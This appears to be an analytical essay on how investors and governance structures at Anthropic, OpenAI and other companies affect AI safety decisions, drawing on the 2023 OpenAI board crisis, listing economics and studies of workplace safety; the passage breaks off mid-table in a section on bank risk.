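If about 9 billion shares counted, a plausible number given the large non-voting stakes of Amazon and Google, a group would need 900 million, equivalent to four-fifths of the shares in Anthropic's public offering. Buying 900 million shares at $88.91 each, the closing price on the second day of trading, would cost about $80 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold.

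Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust, according to a law paper described in Fortune (2026) that nonetheless rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's. Since the listing, the founders can block any attempt to end the trust that needs a majority of the general vote. This protects the trust from shareholders who find it too cautious, as long as the founders want to keep it.

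### Suits to enforce a public benefit

The directors of Anthropic and OpenAI must weigh profit, the company's stated public benefit, and the interests of people the company seriously affects, but only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. Anthropic explains that the law lets directors consider other people's interests but doesn't make directors answerable to those people.

The minimum stake is much larger at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Anthropic's shareholders need $2 million in stock, or about 22,500 shares at $88.91, which many funds can afford. OpenAI isn't listed, so its shareholders must together own 2% of the company, worth about $25 billion at the November price. Microsoft owns more than that, but a fund with $1 billion of OpenAI shares owns only 0.08% and would have to join with other shareholders.

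Even a shareholder with enough shares to sue would probably lose, because courts rarely overrule directors who considered the question in good faith and had no conflict of interest. The same is true in suits over the oversight duty. A shareholder would have a better case if the directors had never considered the public.

Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly (Associated Press, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

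A takeover bid could be such a test. In 2022 Twitter's directors agreed to sell the company to Elon Musk for $44 billion. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control, they generally have to seek the best price. A public benefit corporation's directors can also consider what the buyer would do with the company, so they could refuse a high bid from someone who planned to weaken its safety work.

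OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule for safety and security questions. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, they must consider only the company's mission on these questions, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the Foundation can also stop a model's release. State officials are much better placed than a small shareholder to enforce these promises. But an expert told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure makes a stock market listing difficult, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask them to change the agreement.

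### Protection from both kinds of investor

KSL describes Anthropic's structure as a way to insulate the company from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it thinks is best for humanity. The structure insulates the company equally well from investors who want more caution.

If two funds each bought $20 billion of Anthropic's voting shares, each would own about 2.5% of the ordinary votes. One might want the company to release a model in March, and the other might want six more months of tests. Neither could pass a proposal or elect a director if the founders agreed among themselves, and neither would have enough shares to enforce the trust agreement. Either could sue over the public benefit, but the directors could defend either release date by showing that they had weighed the arguments.

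Control by founders and trustees is good for safety if they are more careful than the average shareholder, which may well be true now. If they become less careful, outside shareholders will have almost no legal way to correct them. A fund that wants the lab to move faster has one advantage, because other shareholders who dislike a delay may sell and lower the share price.

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' votes give similar protection, but no independent trust elects the directors. If Zuckerberg wanted to release a dangerous model, Meta's other shareholders couldn't replace the directors who allowed it.

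### Contract rights

In private funding rounds, large investors can negotiate board seats and vetoes, and they can ask to pay in stages. If the company breaks the agreement, they can go to court.

Anthropic's private investors had some of these rights. loops found that holders of its preferred shares, the kind that private investors usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed approval from either that director or 61% of the board. On a full board of seven, 61% meant five directors, so the trust's four could not have made those decisions alone. The list of decisions was in an agreement that Anthropic hadn't published. Since the listing, the general vote, which the founders control, has filled Razavi's seat.

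Investors can influence a lab's structure by attaching conditions to their funding. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't reorganise its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI reorganised in October. An investor could attach a safety condition in the same way, by making half of its money depend on whether the lab gives an outside evaluator access to its most capable models.

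Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years and have no private funding rounds, but KSL carried a report in October 2026 that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI. Buyers in a sale that large might be able to ask for something in return, even though Zuckerberg would still control the votes.

Anthropic's suppliers still have contracts with it. Zinner describes terms that set when the company can draw on promised financing, which chip deliveries release more money, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. These terms protect the suppliers' money, but Zinner points out that they don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

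Google gave up some of this power at the listing. It had promised Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing, subject to conditions. It then paid about $10 billion for new shares, which reduced the remaining promise to $10 billion. Anthropic now has half the money without meeting those conditions, and Google's new shares carry no vote on general matters.

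## What did OpenAI's investors do when its board fired Sam Altman?

OpenAI's investors had very few formal powers in November 2023. They owned stakes in a for-profit company that a nonprofit controlled, and only the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive. The directors fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

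OpenAI's investors had signed a statement that its charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake, according to *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023). Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors who fired Altman, testified that she had believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra reported.

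McCauley was giving evidence in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, against the company, Altman and Microsoft for allegedly betraying the nonprofit's mission. The trial, which began in spring 2026, produced most of the best evidence about the crisis, though GeekWire, a technology news site, notes that many of the exhibits were a partial record chosen to support Musk's case.

### Five days in November

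The board had three OpenAI employees (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo). On Friday, Sutskever and the outsiders voted 4–0 to fire Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Mira Murati, their choice for interim chief executive, warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

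OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, made his first call to Joshua Kushner, the founder of Thrive Capital. Lightcap expected a panicked investor, but Kushner asked how he could help, according to *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital* (Beltran, 2023). The two men talked around the clock for the next five days.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* reported that by Saturday, Microsoft and Thrive were helping to organise Altman's return. Altman told investors he would want a new board, and he was also discussing a new company with former colleagues. That evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had papers ready to set up a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could support Altman.

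On Sunday, Microsoft, Thrive and the investment firm Tiger Global were trying to replace the board and considering possible directors, including former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor (Mollman 2023, *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*). The directors refused to give way and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Shortly before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

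On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed their letter and apologised for his part in the firing. Some investors were considering lawsuits against the board, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was among OpenAI's earliest investors, predicted a "multi-month legal battle" if D'Angelo held out. Press reports also named the venture firm Sequoia among those trying to reinstate Altman, but gave much less detail about what it did.

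Microsoft publicly confirmed on Tuesday that any OpenAI employee could have a job there. At about 10 p.m. that night in San Francisco, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a new board.

### Where the investors' leverage came from

Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI gave it the right to appoint a director, but it never used that right and the 2023 agreements left it out, according to a footnote in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the British competition regulator, the CMA. Microsoft could still block certain major decisions, such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, but the board didn't need its consent to fire Altman.

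Microsoft's real power was practical, because it was the only company supplying OpenAI's computing and had not yet delivered all of the $13 billion it had promised. It also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued without the company. The CMA's published decision describes no threat to cut off computing that week, although the regulator removed many passages for confidentiality. Microsoft may not have needed to make a threat, because OpenAI's managers already knew that Microsoft ran their computers.

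Microsoft's job offer threatened the board more directly. Microsoft calculated that hiring OpenAI's staff, matching their pay and replacing the shares they had not yet earned would cost about $25 billion, or about $32 million each if divided equally among 770 people. *OpenAI’s investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) reports that Microsoft's shares rose nearly 2% to a record on Monday, so its shareholders apparently didn't mind the idea.

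The offer also protected Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. In January 2023, Smith had projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony. Nadella said the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's staff to join a competitor.

Thrive's leverage came from a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors buy shares from a private company's employees. Thrive was leading an offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close at the beginning of December, according to Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI “boardroom coup” that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023). Bloomberg reported that Thrive had not yet sent the money but still planned to go ahead if Altman returned.

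Earlier in 2023, Thrive had invested at a valuation of $29 billion. Shares worth $2 million at the tender price were worth about $670,000 at that earlier valuation, and might be worth nothing if OpenAI collapsed. Employees who owned shares therefore had a reason to want the sale completed, even without a call from Thrive. Those who moved to Microsoft might be compensated, but a completed sale would pay cash within weeks.

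The venture investors had no equivalent of Microsoft's licence. Thrive's earlier investment of nearly $130 million would have been worth about $385 million at the tender price. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* valued Khosla's original $50 million investment at $4.3 billion by multiplying it by the rise in OpenAI's valuation. The true figure was probably lower because of dilution. If Altman and the staff had moved to Microsoft, these investors could have lost almost all of that value.

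### Why did the board fire Altman?

The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave fuller reasons under oath. Toner cited concerns about his honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and complaints from two senior managers about how he ran the company (Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

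Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At the other directors' request, he wrote a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Piedmont Exedra (2026) wrote that the report also accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most work).

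Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, according to Futurism. Toner has said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Toner and McCauley also had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. McCauley called that "extremely concerning", and Toner said she was used to the board not being well informed.

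Other evidence suggests that safety was not the reason for the firing. Shear said during the crisis that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, but that the old board had not acted over concerns about product safety. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The review can't settle the matter, because OpenAI published only a summary and the new directors had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

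I think the board fired Altman mainly because the directors doubted his candour, and partly because of complaints about his management. Safety mattered because the directors couldn't oversee it if they didn't believe what he told them. But none of them has described the firing as an attempt to stop or delay a particular dangerous model.

On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advice and dismissed his claims (Fortune, 2026). The jurors therefore never had to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders betray the nonprofit (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk said he would appeal.

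### Did capital override a safety decision?

The best evidence for this view is that investors helped remove directors whose job was to put the mission before profit. Toner and McCauley left, and Hetzner described their replacements, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, as friendlier to investors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the old ones' safety experience.

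Altman also asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors while he negotiated his return. The trial made public the names they discussed, which GeekWire published:

| Candidate | Microsoft's view | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google's cloud business | Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, objected | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, then Nadella objected | Did not join |
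| Larry Summers, former US treasury secretary | Smith thought him too risky | Joined at once |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |

Nadella said he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to competitors. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of his own suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". He also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's opinions. Summers's appointment supports the second claim, and the CMA concluded that Microsoft's role in choosing the board was not decisive.

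Investors had been pressing for Altman's return since Saturday, but the directors still appointed Emmett Shear as interim CEO on Sunday night. They gave way only after nearly the whole staff threatened to leave, which suggests that investors did not override the board on their own. If the firing was mainly about honesty, it is also a poor example of investors overruling a safety decision, although the outcome still weakened the people responsible for overseeing safety.

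### Did the employees decide it?

The people who changed their minds said they had feared losing the staff and the company. Sutskever testified that he voted to reinstate Altman because he thought the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the move "a Hail Mary". Murati, despite her complaints about Altman, supported his return because she believed the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", in the words of Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

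The CMA concluded from the companies' internal documents that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Staff and executives had organised the letter themselves. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI. But the regulator thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

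Investors made the employees' threat to leave much easier to carry out. The letter said staff would go to Microsoft, and the pending share sale gave many of them a financial reason to want Altman back. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI, and Altman could have started a new company, but only Microsoft could offer to keep the team together with the computers it was already using and a licence to its past work.

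Some employees signed the letter for reasons other than money. Campbell signed although she worried about safety. She testified that she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Some employees may have trusted Altman more than a board that had told them almost nothing.

I think the employees' threat finally made the directors give in, and that Microsoft did more than any other outsider to make that threat credible. The employees were also shareholders, so it is too simple to ask whether staff or investors won.

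### Did investors object to an unexplained decision?

Nadella testified that he asked directors for their specific reasons for firing Altman and never got a clear answer. He called their handling of it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft was a defendant when he testified and had an incentive to deny that it had dismissed safety concerns.

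An email from that Sunday morning makes his account more believable. In it, Scott told Nadella and others that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over various issues (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). Microsoft's executives seem to have thought they were dealing with a personal conflict. In public, Nadella complained that "surprises are bad" (Jones, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, 2023).

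However, the investors chose a side before they had an explanation. Within about a day they were working to reinstate Altman, when they couldn't have known whether he had misled the board about an expense claim or a dangerous model. Their money was at risk either way. A clear public account of the skipped safety review might have won over some employees and embarrassed Microsoft, but nothing in the investors' conduct suggests they would have accepted a well-explained decision that cost them billions.

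### Could investors use the same power for caution?

In principle, investors can act as a check on a reckless lab. Microsoft could have refused to provide computing for a training run it considered reckless, and Thrive could have attached a safety condition to its purchase of OpenAI shares. The crisis showed that investors with no votes can affect who runs a lab that depends on them.

In November 2023, Altman, most of the staff and the investors all wanted him back as CEO. An investor asking for caution, however, would usually be asking the company's leaders, staff and other investors to give something up. If Thrive had agreed to buy employees' shares only if OpenAI delayed its next model by six months, employees waiting for their money would have blamed Thrive, and another fund might have bought the shares without that condition.

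Thrive could have helped the board by promising to buy the shares at the $86 billion valuation no matter who ran OpenAI. Employees would then have had less reason to fear Altman's departure. But Thrive expected the company to be worth far less without him, and few funds could justify such a promise to their clients.

Microsoft could have supported the directors simply by saying that it would keep supplying computing and would not hire OpenAI's staff. But it would then have risked losing those people to Google or Amazon. An investor that wanted to back a cautious board would have needed other companies to agree not to hire the staff either.

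### What changed afterwards

The share sale was back on track once Altman returned (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*). Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. D'Angelo was the only director who had voted to fire him and stayed on the board. Altman later said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure (California Insider).

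The board grew to ten members by January 2025, which could make a sudden firing by four people less likely. It also gained some safety expertise when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August 2024. He now chairs the board's safety committee. Meanwhile, OpenAI disbanded the team researching how to control very powerful AI and the team preparing for the wider risks of such AI, and Campbell left.

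Microsoft gained less formal power than Nadella's comments had suggested. According to reports in late November 2023, neither Microsoft nor other investors would get board seats (Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*). Microsoft could send a non-voting board observer from December, but gave up that right in July 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

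OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft. From January 2025 it could buy more of its computing from other companies, and by May 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to make Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. Microsoft still had a veto over OpenAI's 2025 conversion, but it would now find it harder to offer all of OpenAI's staff a ready-made replacement for their company.

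The investors' known demands after the firing were about control and stability. Microsoft reportedly would accept Altman's return to OpenAI only if the directors resigned and the company changed its governance to prevent another such upheaval. SoftBank later made part of its investment depend on OpenAI's for-profit conversion. Neither investor is known to have made its funding depend on safety tests or on a board able to stop a release. But investment contracts are mostly confidential, so some investors may have negotiated undisclosed safety terms.

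## Do investors who seek growth push labs to take more risk?

Investors can make a lab less careful without ever asking it to skip a safety test. If they paid a high price for its shares because they expected fast growth, its managers already know what a delay would do to that price. People who think growth capital makes labs reckless reason roughly as follows:

1. Most of a lab's value comes from profits it hasn't earned yet.
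2. Venture funds make most of their money from a few huge successes, so they like bold bets.
3. A lab has to keep raising money to pay for computing power.
4. A lab that pauses loses ground to rivals that don't.

If all this is true, a lab that depends on investors who seek growth will tend to release models sooner and test them less than it otherwise would, even if everyone involved worries about safety.

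### A price that assumes growth

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which would be $68 billion over a year at that rate. After its first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, or 26 times that annual revenue.

For a buyer that day to earn 10% a year for five years, Anthropic would have to be worth $2.8 trillion in 2031. If investors then valued it at five times its annual revenue, that revenue would have to be about $560 billion, more than eight times the present rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup what it has promised to spend on computing.

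Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

A high share price also gives shareholders more to lose if an accident ruins the company, so they have reason to want care as well as speed. But they will notice within months if a model is late, while a skipped test may do no visible harm for years.

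### Venture funds and rare successes

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, calls venture funds' reliance on rare successes the bedrock of startup finance. In an invented example, a fund puts $10 million into each of 30 startups. Each startup can follow a cautious plan that is certain to double the fund's money, or a bold plan with a 10% chance of multiplying it by 50 and a 90% chance of losing it all. If all 30 are cautious, the fund ends up with $600 million. If all 30 are bold, it can expect three successes worth $1.5 billion in total, with only a 4% chance that every startup fails. A founder with only one startup might well prefer the cautious plan.

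The fund in this example risks only its own money. Limited liability makes the bold plan dangerous to others, because the fund loses the same $10 million whether the startup causes a disaster or fails without harming anyone. Shareholders of a heavily indebted bank have a similar reason to gamble.

The pursuit of venture returns explains less about the largest labs today. Nobody who bought Anthropic shares at a $1.75 trillion valuation can hope to multiply the money by 100, because the company would then be worth more than the world produces in a year. Early investors could hope for that, but some also cared about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Weiss points out that the big technology companies that invest in AI startups often care more about early access to the technology, or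 new customers for their own products, than about the return on their shares.

OpenAI once tried to weaken the profit motive by capping what its investors could earn. Weiss doubts that caps work as intended. Suppose an investor's stake is worth $1 billion and the cap is also $1 billion. The investor will reject a gamble that might double or halve the company's value, because they would bear the loss but couldn't keep the gain. But the investor will also oppose a safety programme that would cut the stake to $900 million this year and raise it to $1.5 billion later, because they couldn't keep anything above the cap.

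### Computing bills and rivals

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo says it will pay for them over the next two decades. It signs long contracts partly because short ones cost much more. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which helped turn the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. But long contracts leave the company with bills it must pay even if it decides to slow down.

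Investors who supply money or computing power can influence a lab without holding a majority of its votes. Weiss argues that even directors who care only about the public may give in if they think the company will otherwise fail, and OpenAI's directors faced roughly that choice in November 2023.

Anthropic also lost some ground to rivals in 2026 even though it did not pause. Mowshowitz attributes its slower third quarter partly to users' dislike of some of its models and to Astra, OpenAI's impressive competing model. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about another $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Altman has called the competition a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was bad, NPR reported.

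Competition would pressure labs even without growth investors. Alphabet can pay for Google DeepMind's models with advertising profits, and it still competes hard with OpenAI and Anthropic. If Alphabet releases models as hastily as labs that rely on outside money, then the need to raise money is probably not the main reason labs rush, though Alphabet's shareholders want growth too.

### What would a 90-day delay cost?

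Sharma proposes that finance chiefs estimate the cost of a 90-day delay, and this estimate is a useful way to compare these pressures. A lab that delays its next model can still sell the old ones, so the table is based on the assumption that a delay stops revenue from growing for one quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, while its operating expenses grew by $6.9 billion. The estimated loss of share value is based on the assumption that investors want a return of 10% a year, so a company worth $1.75 trillion is worth 1.75 ÷ 1.1^0.25 = $1.71 trillion if all its growth comes a quarter of a year later.

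| What the delay affects | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales stay level instead of growing by another $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion less revenue |
| Operating profit | Sales stay level and expenses grow by another $6.9 billion | A loss of $7.5 billion |
| Share value | All growth comes 90 days later | $41 billion lower |
| Share value | Growth comes 90 days later and rivals keep 10% of future sales | $212 billion lower |

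A loss of $7.5 billion is about 3% of the $264 billion that Anthropic could draw on. That total combines the $146.6 billion it had available at the end of September, including a credit line, according to Nolan, with the $117.6 billion, before fees, that it raised in November.

The fall in share value is a much bigger deterrent to delaying a model, and most of it depends on how many sales the lab is assumed to lose to rivals. If customers came back as soon as the new model appeared, shareholders would lose about $41 billion. If a tenth of future sales went to rivals permanently, they would lose five times as much. Most of that extra loss would disappear if every lab had to delay.

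### Financial pressure and safety in other industries

Workers seem to be injured more often at companies that narrowly meet financial targets. In 2005 eBay's shares fell 22% after its quarterly profit was one cent per share below analysts' forecasts. Managers who fear such a fall may delay safety training or ask staff to work faster. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested this idea with injury records that American employers had to report to the government.

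Their data covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 annual reports from individual workplaces, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They compared companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. OHS Insider, a trade publication, reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just met forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. That is about 417 injuries per 10,000 workers instead of 370. Injury rates at the companies that met or just beat forecasts were still 5% to 15% higher after the researchers allowed for other differences between the companies.

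The companies with more injuries had also cut discretionary spending or got more output from each worker, as one would expect if managers were neglecting safety to reach a target. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that the link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts. Financial pressure therefore seems to do less damage when the company has to pay for the harm, or when somebody else can insist on safety.

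Analysts may also improve safety by watching companies closely. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, and managers at those companies discussed safety more often on investor calls. The same analysts could easily have both effects, since they can ask about accidents and still punish a company for narrowly missing a forecast.

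#### What happened when owners changed

A private equity firm buys whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after such firms took over listed American companies, though many people expect them to cut costs at workers' expense. The study matched official injury records to 244 companies bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared their workplaces with others of similar size in the same industries. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees relative to the comparison group, a drop of 11.1% to 15.0%.

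Injury rates fell more after buyouts at companies that many analysts had followed, or whose big shareholders had traded often. The buyouts may have freed managers from pressure to meet quarterly forecasts, though Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative. The new owners still sought profit. They were more likely to take a company public again, usually the most profitable way to sell it, when its injury rate had fallen further.

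The results for pollution are different. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, studied American greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. Private companies without a private equity owner were less likely to pollute, or to pay environmental penalties, than similar listed companies. Private companies with a private equity owner were no better than listed ones. The results probably differ because an injured worker costs the owner money, while most of the damage from pollution falls on strangers. An AI catastrophe would be more like pollution. But among listed companies, those with more mutual fund ownership had lower emissions, so it is hard to blame outside shareholders in general.

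The most relevant evidence for rare disasters comes from coal mining. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) followed 4,257 American mines, some of which passed between private and listed owners. Because it compared the same mine under different owners, differences in geology or equipment can't easily explain the results. When a mine came under listed ownership, deaths rose sharply, and violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%. The violations most likely to cause an accident did not increase.

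Coal production per hour rose by 13.2%, and violations increased mostly at the mines that had become most productive. The effect appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that managers of listed companies were most afraid of losing their jobs in those years, because distant shareholders couldn't tell bad luck from bad management. The disclosure law that made listed companies' mines safer after 2010 evidently did not prevent this kind of risk.

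If AI labs behave like these mines, then when revenue disappoints, investor pressure will lead managers to drop the tests that nearly always find nothing, but not the most obvious precautions.

### Signs of pressure at the labs

Investors helped bring about OpenAI's 2025 conversion, which SoftBank had made a condition of half its funding. The original plan would have taken control away from the nonprofit and reportedly removed the caps on investors' returns. Weiss describes a public letter, signed by three Nobel laureates among others, that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block it. The final conversion did remove the caps, but the nonprofit kept control, and the attorneys general obtained the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

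Altman said in September 2026 that a stock market listing would be "ill-advised" for now, as Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. If he wanted to wait mainly because of safety rather than slower growth, he presumably expected public shareholders to make work on safety more difficult. OpenAI kept raising money from private investors.

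On the same day, Amodei published an essay calling on labs to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. AI shares fell around the world the following Monday. The fall is some of the best direct evidence that investors dislike slowdowns, though they were reacting to a possible slowdown of the whole industry, to Altman's remarks and to a week of alarming statements from researchers. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would mind such calls unless the companies actually stopped training models and buying computing power. Anthropic had made $517 billion of computing commitments in the 11 months to August, according to figures Randall took from The Information.

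Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, its employees stand to lose money if a delay lowers the share price. Tallarita's warning about share-price pressure therefore applies to the people who make safety decisions. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of the company's equity, so a 12% fall, as in the last row of the table, would cost them about $28 billion, or $5.3 million each on average. Employees other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their shares on the first day, so they couldn't quickly protect themselves from such a fall.

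Wealth can also make people more independent. An engineer who has already sold shares for $4 million can afford to resign over a dangerous release, or to ignore a threat to next year's bonus. The risk is greatest while employees still have most of their wealth in shares they can't sell. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that so much new money would also "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

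On the day of the listing, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, accused Anthropic of telling investors and the public different things. DMNews reported him as saying that its leaders warn that self-improving AI could cause human extinction, but boast to prospective investors that their work on it is their "competitive advantage". Anthropic does not seem to have hidden this plan, because Mowshowitz found much the same one in the public prospectus. But it does have a conflict of interest, because it has raised money from people who expect it to profit from a process it describes as dangerous.

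### Can a well-funded lab resist?

When Amodei promised to take as long as safety required, he added that the company's stronger finances "only" strengthened its resolve. A lab with plenty of cash doesn't have to release a model to pay next month's bills. Hartzmark and Shue's study of polluters provides some evidence that money helps, as does Cohn and colleagues' finding that injuries fell less after buyouts that left a company with more debt.

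But Anthropic's cash would cover a short pause far more easily than a long one. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level while its expenses kept growing by $6.9 billion each quarter, it would lose about $72 billion in the first year and $183 billion in the second. Those losses would use up nearly all of its $264 billion. This estimate is crude because some of the expenses are not paid in cash and the company could cut others. Still, much of the money it has raised will go towards computing contracts that make sense only if the business keeps growing.

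Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote, which protects them from impatient shareholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Gilje and Wittry's results give this kind of arrangement some support, since they suggest that private owners with close ties to a mine ran it more safely than listed companies did. However, Anthropic's founders each hold more than $20 billion of its shares, so they have a large personal interest in growth as well as the power to resist it.

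Amodei's promise may also cover less than it seems to. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow the overall advance of AI only if those rivals slow down too. If so, Anthropic could keep its promise by testing every model properly, even while training each new one as fast as it can.

### Conduct that would settle the argument

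Anthropic's amended prospectus says the company may "imminently" reach the point at which, under its safety policy, AI counts as having dramatically accelerated progress, Rijo reports. Extra safety requirements would then apply. If Anthropic meets them even though a release slips, that will be good evidence for Amodei's side of the argument. The critics will have a stronger case if it raises the threshold shortly before reaching it, without a convincing technical reason.

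A delay is also stronger evidence that a lab can resist investors when the delay is expensive, and Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview probably wasn't. The evidence would be much stronger if a lab held back a model its competitors could already match, and kept to that decision while its shares fell.

To look for the pattern that Gilje and Wittry found in coal, outsiders would need to know how many days each lab spends testing a finished model, how much computing power its safety teams get, and how much access it gives outside evaluators. If these figures fall after a disappointing quarter and recover when growth returns, financial pressure is probably affecting safety. If they fall whenever a rival releases a better model, regardless of revenue, competition is the more likely cause, and a lab with more patient shareholders would probably make the same cuts.

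## Did banks with stronger shareholders take more risk before 2008?

Banks borrow most of the money they use, so their shareholders can gain from a bet that loses money on average. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 95 to its depositors and other lenders. Its managers can make a bet that is equally likely to leave it with assets of 120 or 70.

| | Without the bet | Bet succeeds | Bet fails | Average if the bank bets |
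|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 120 | 70 | 95 |
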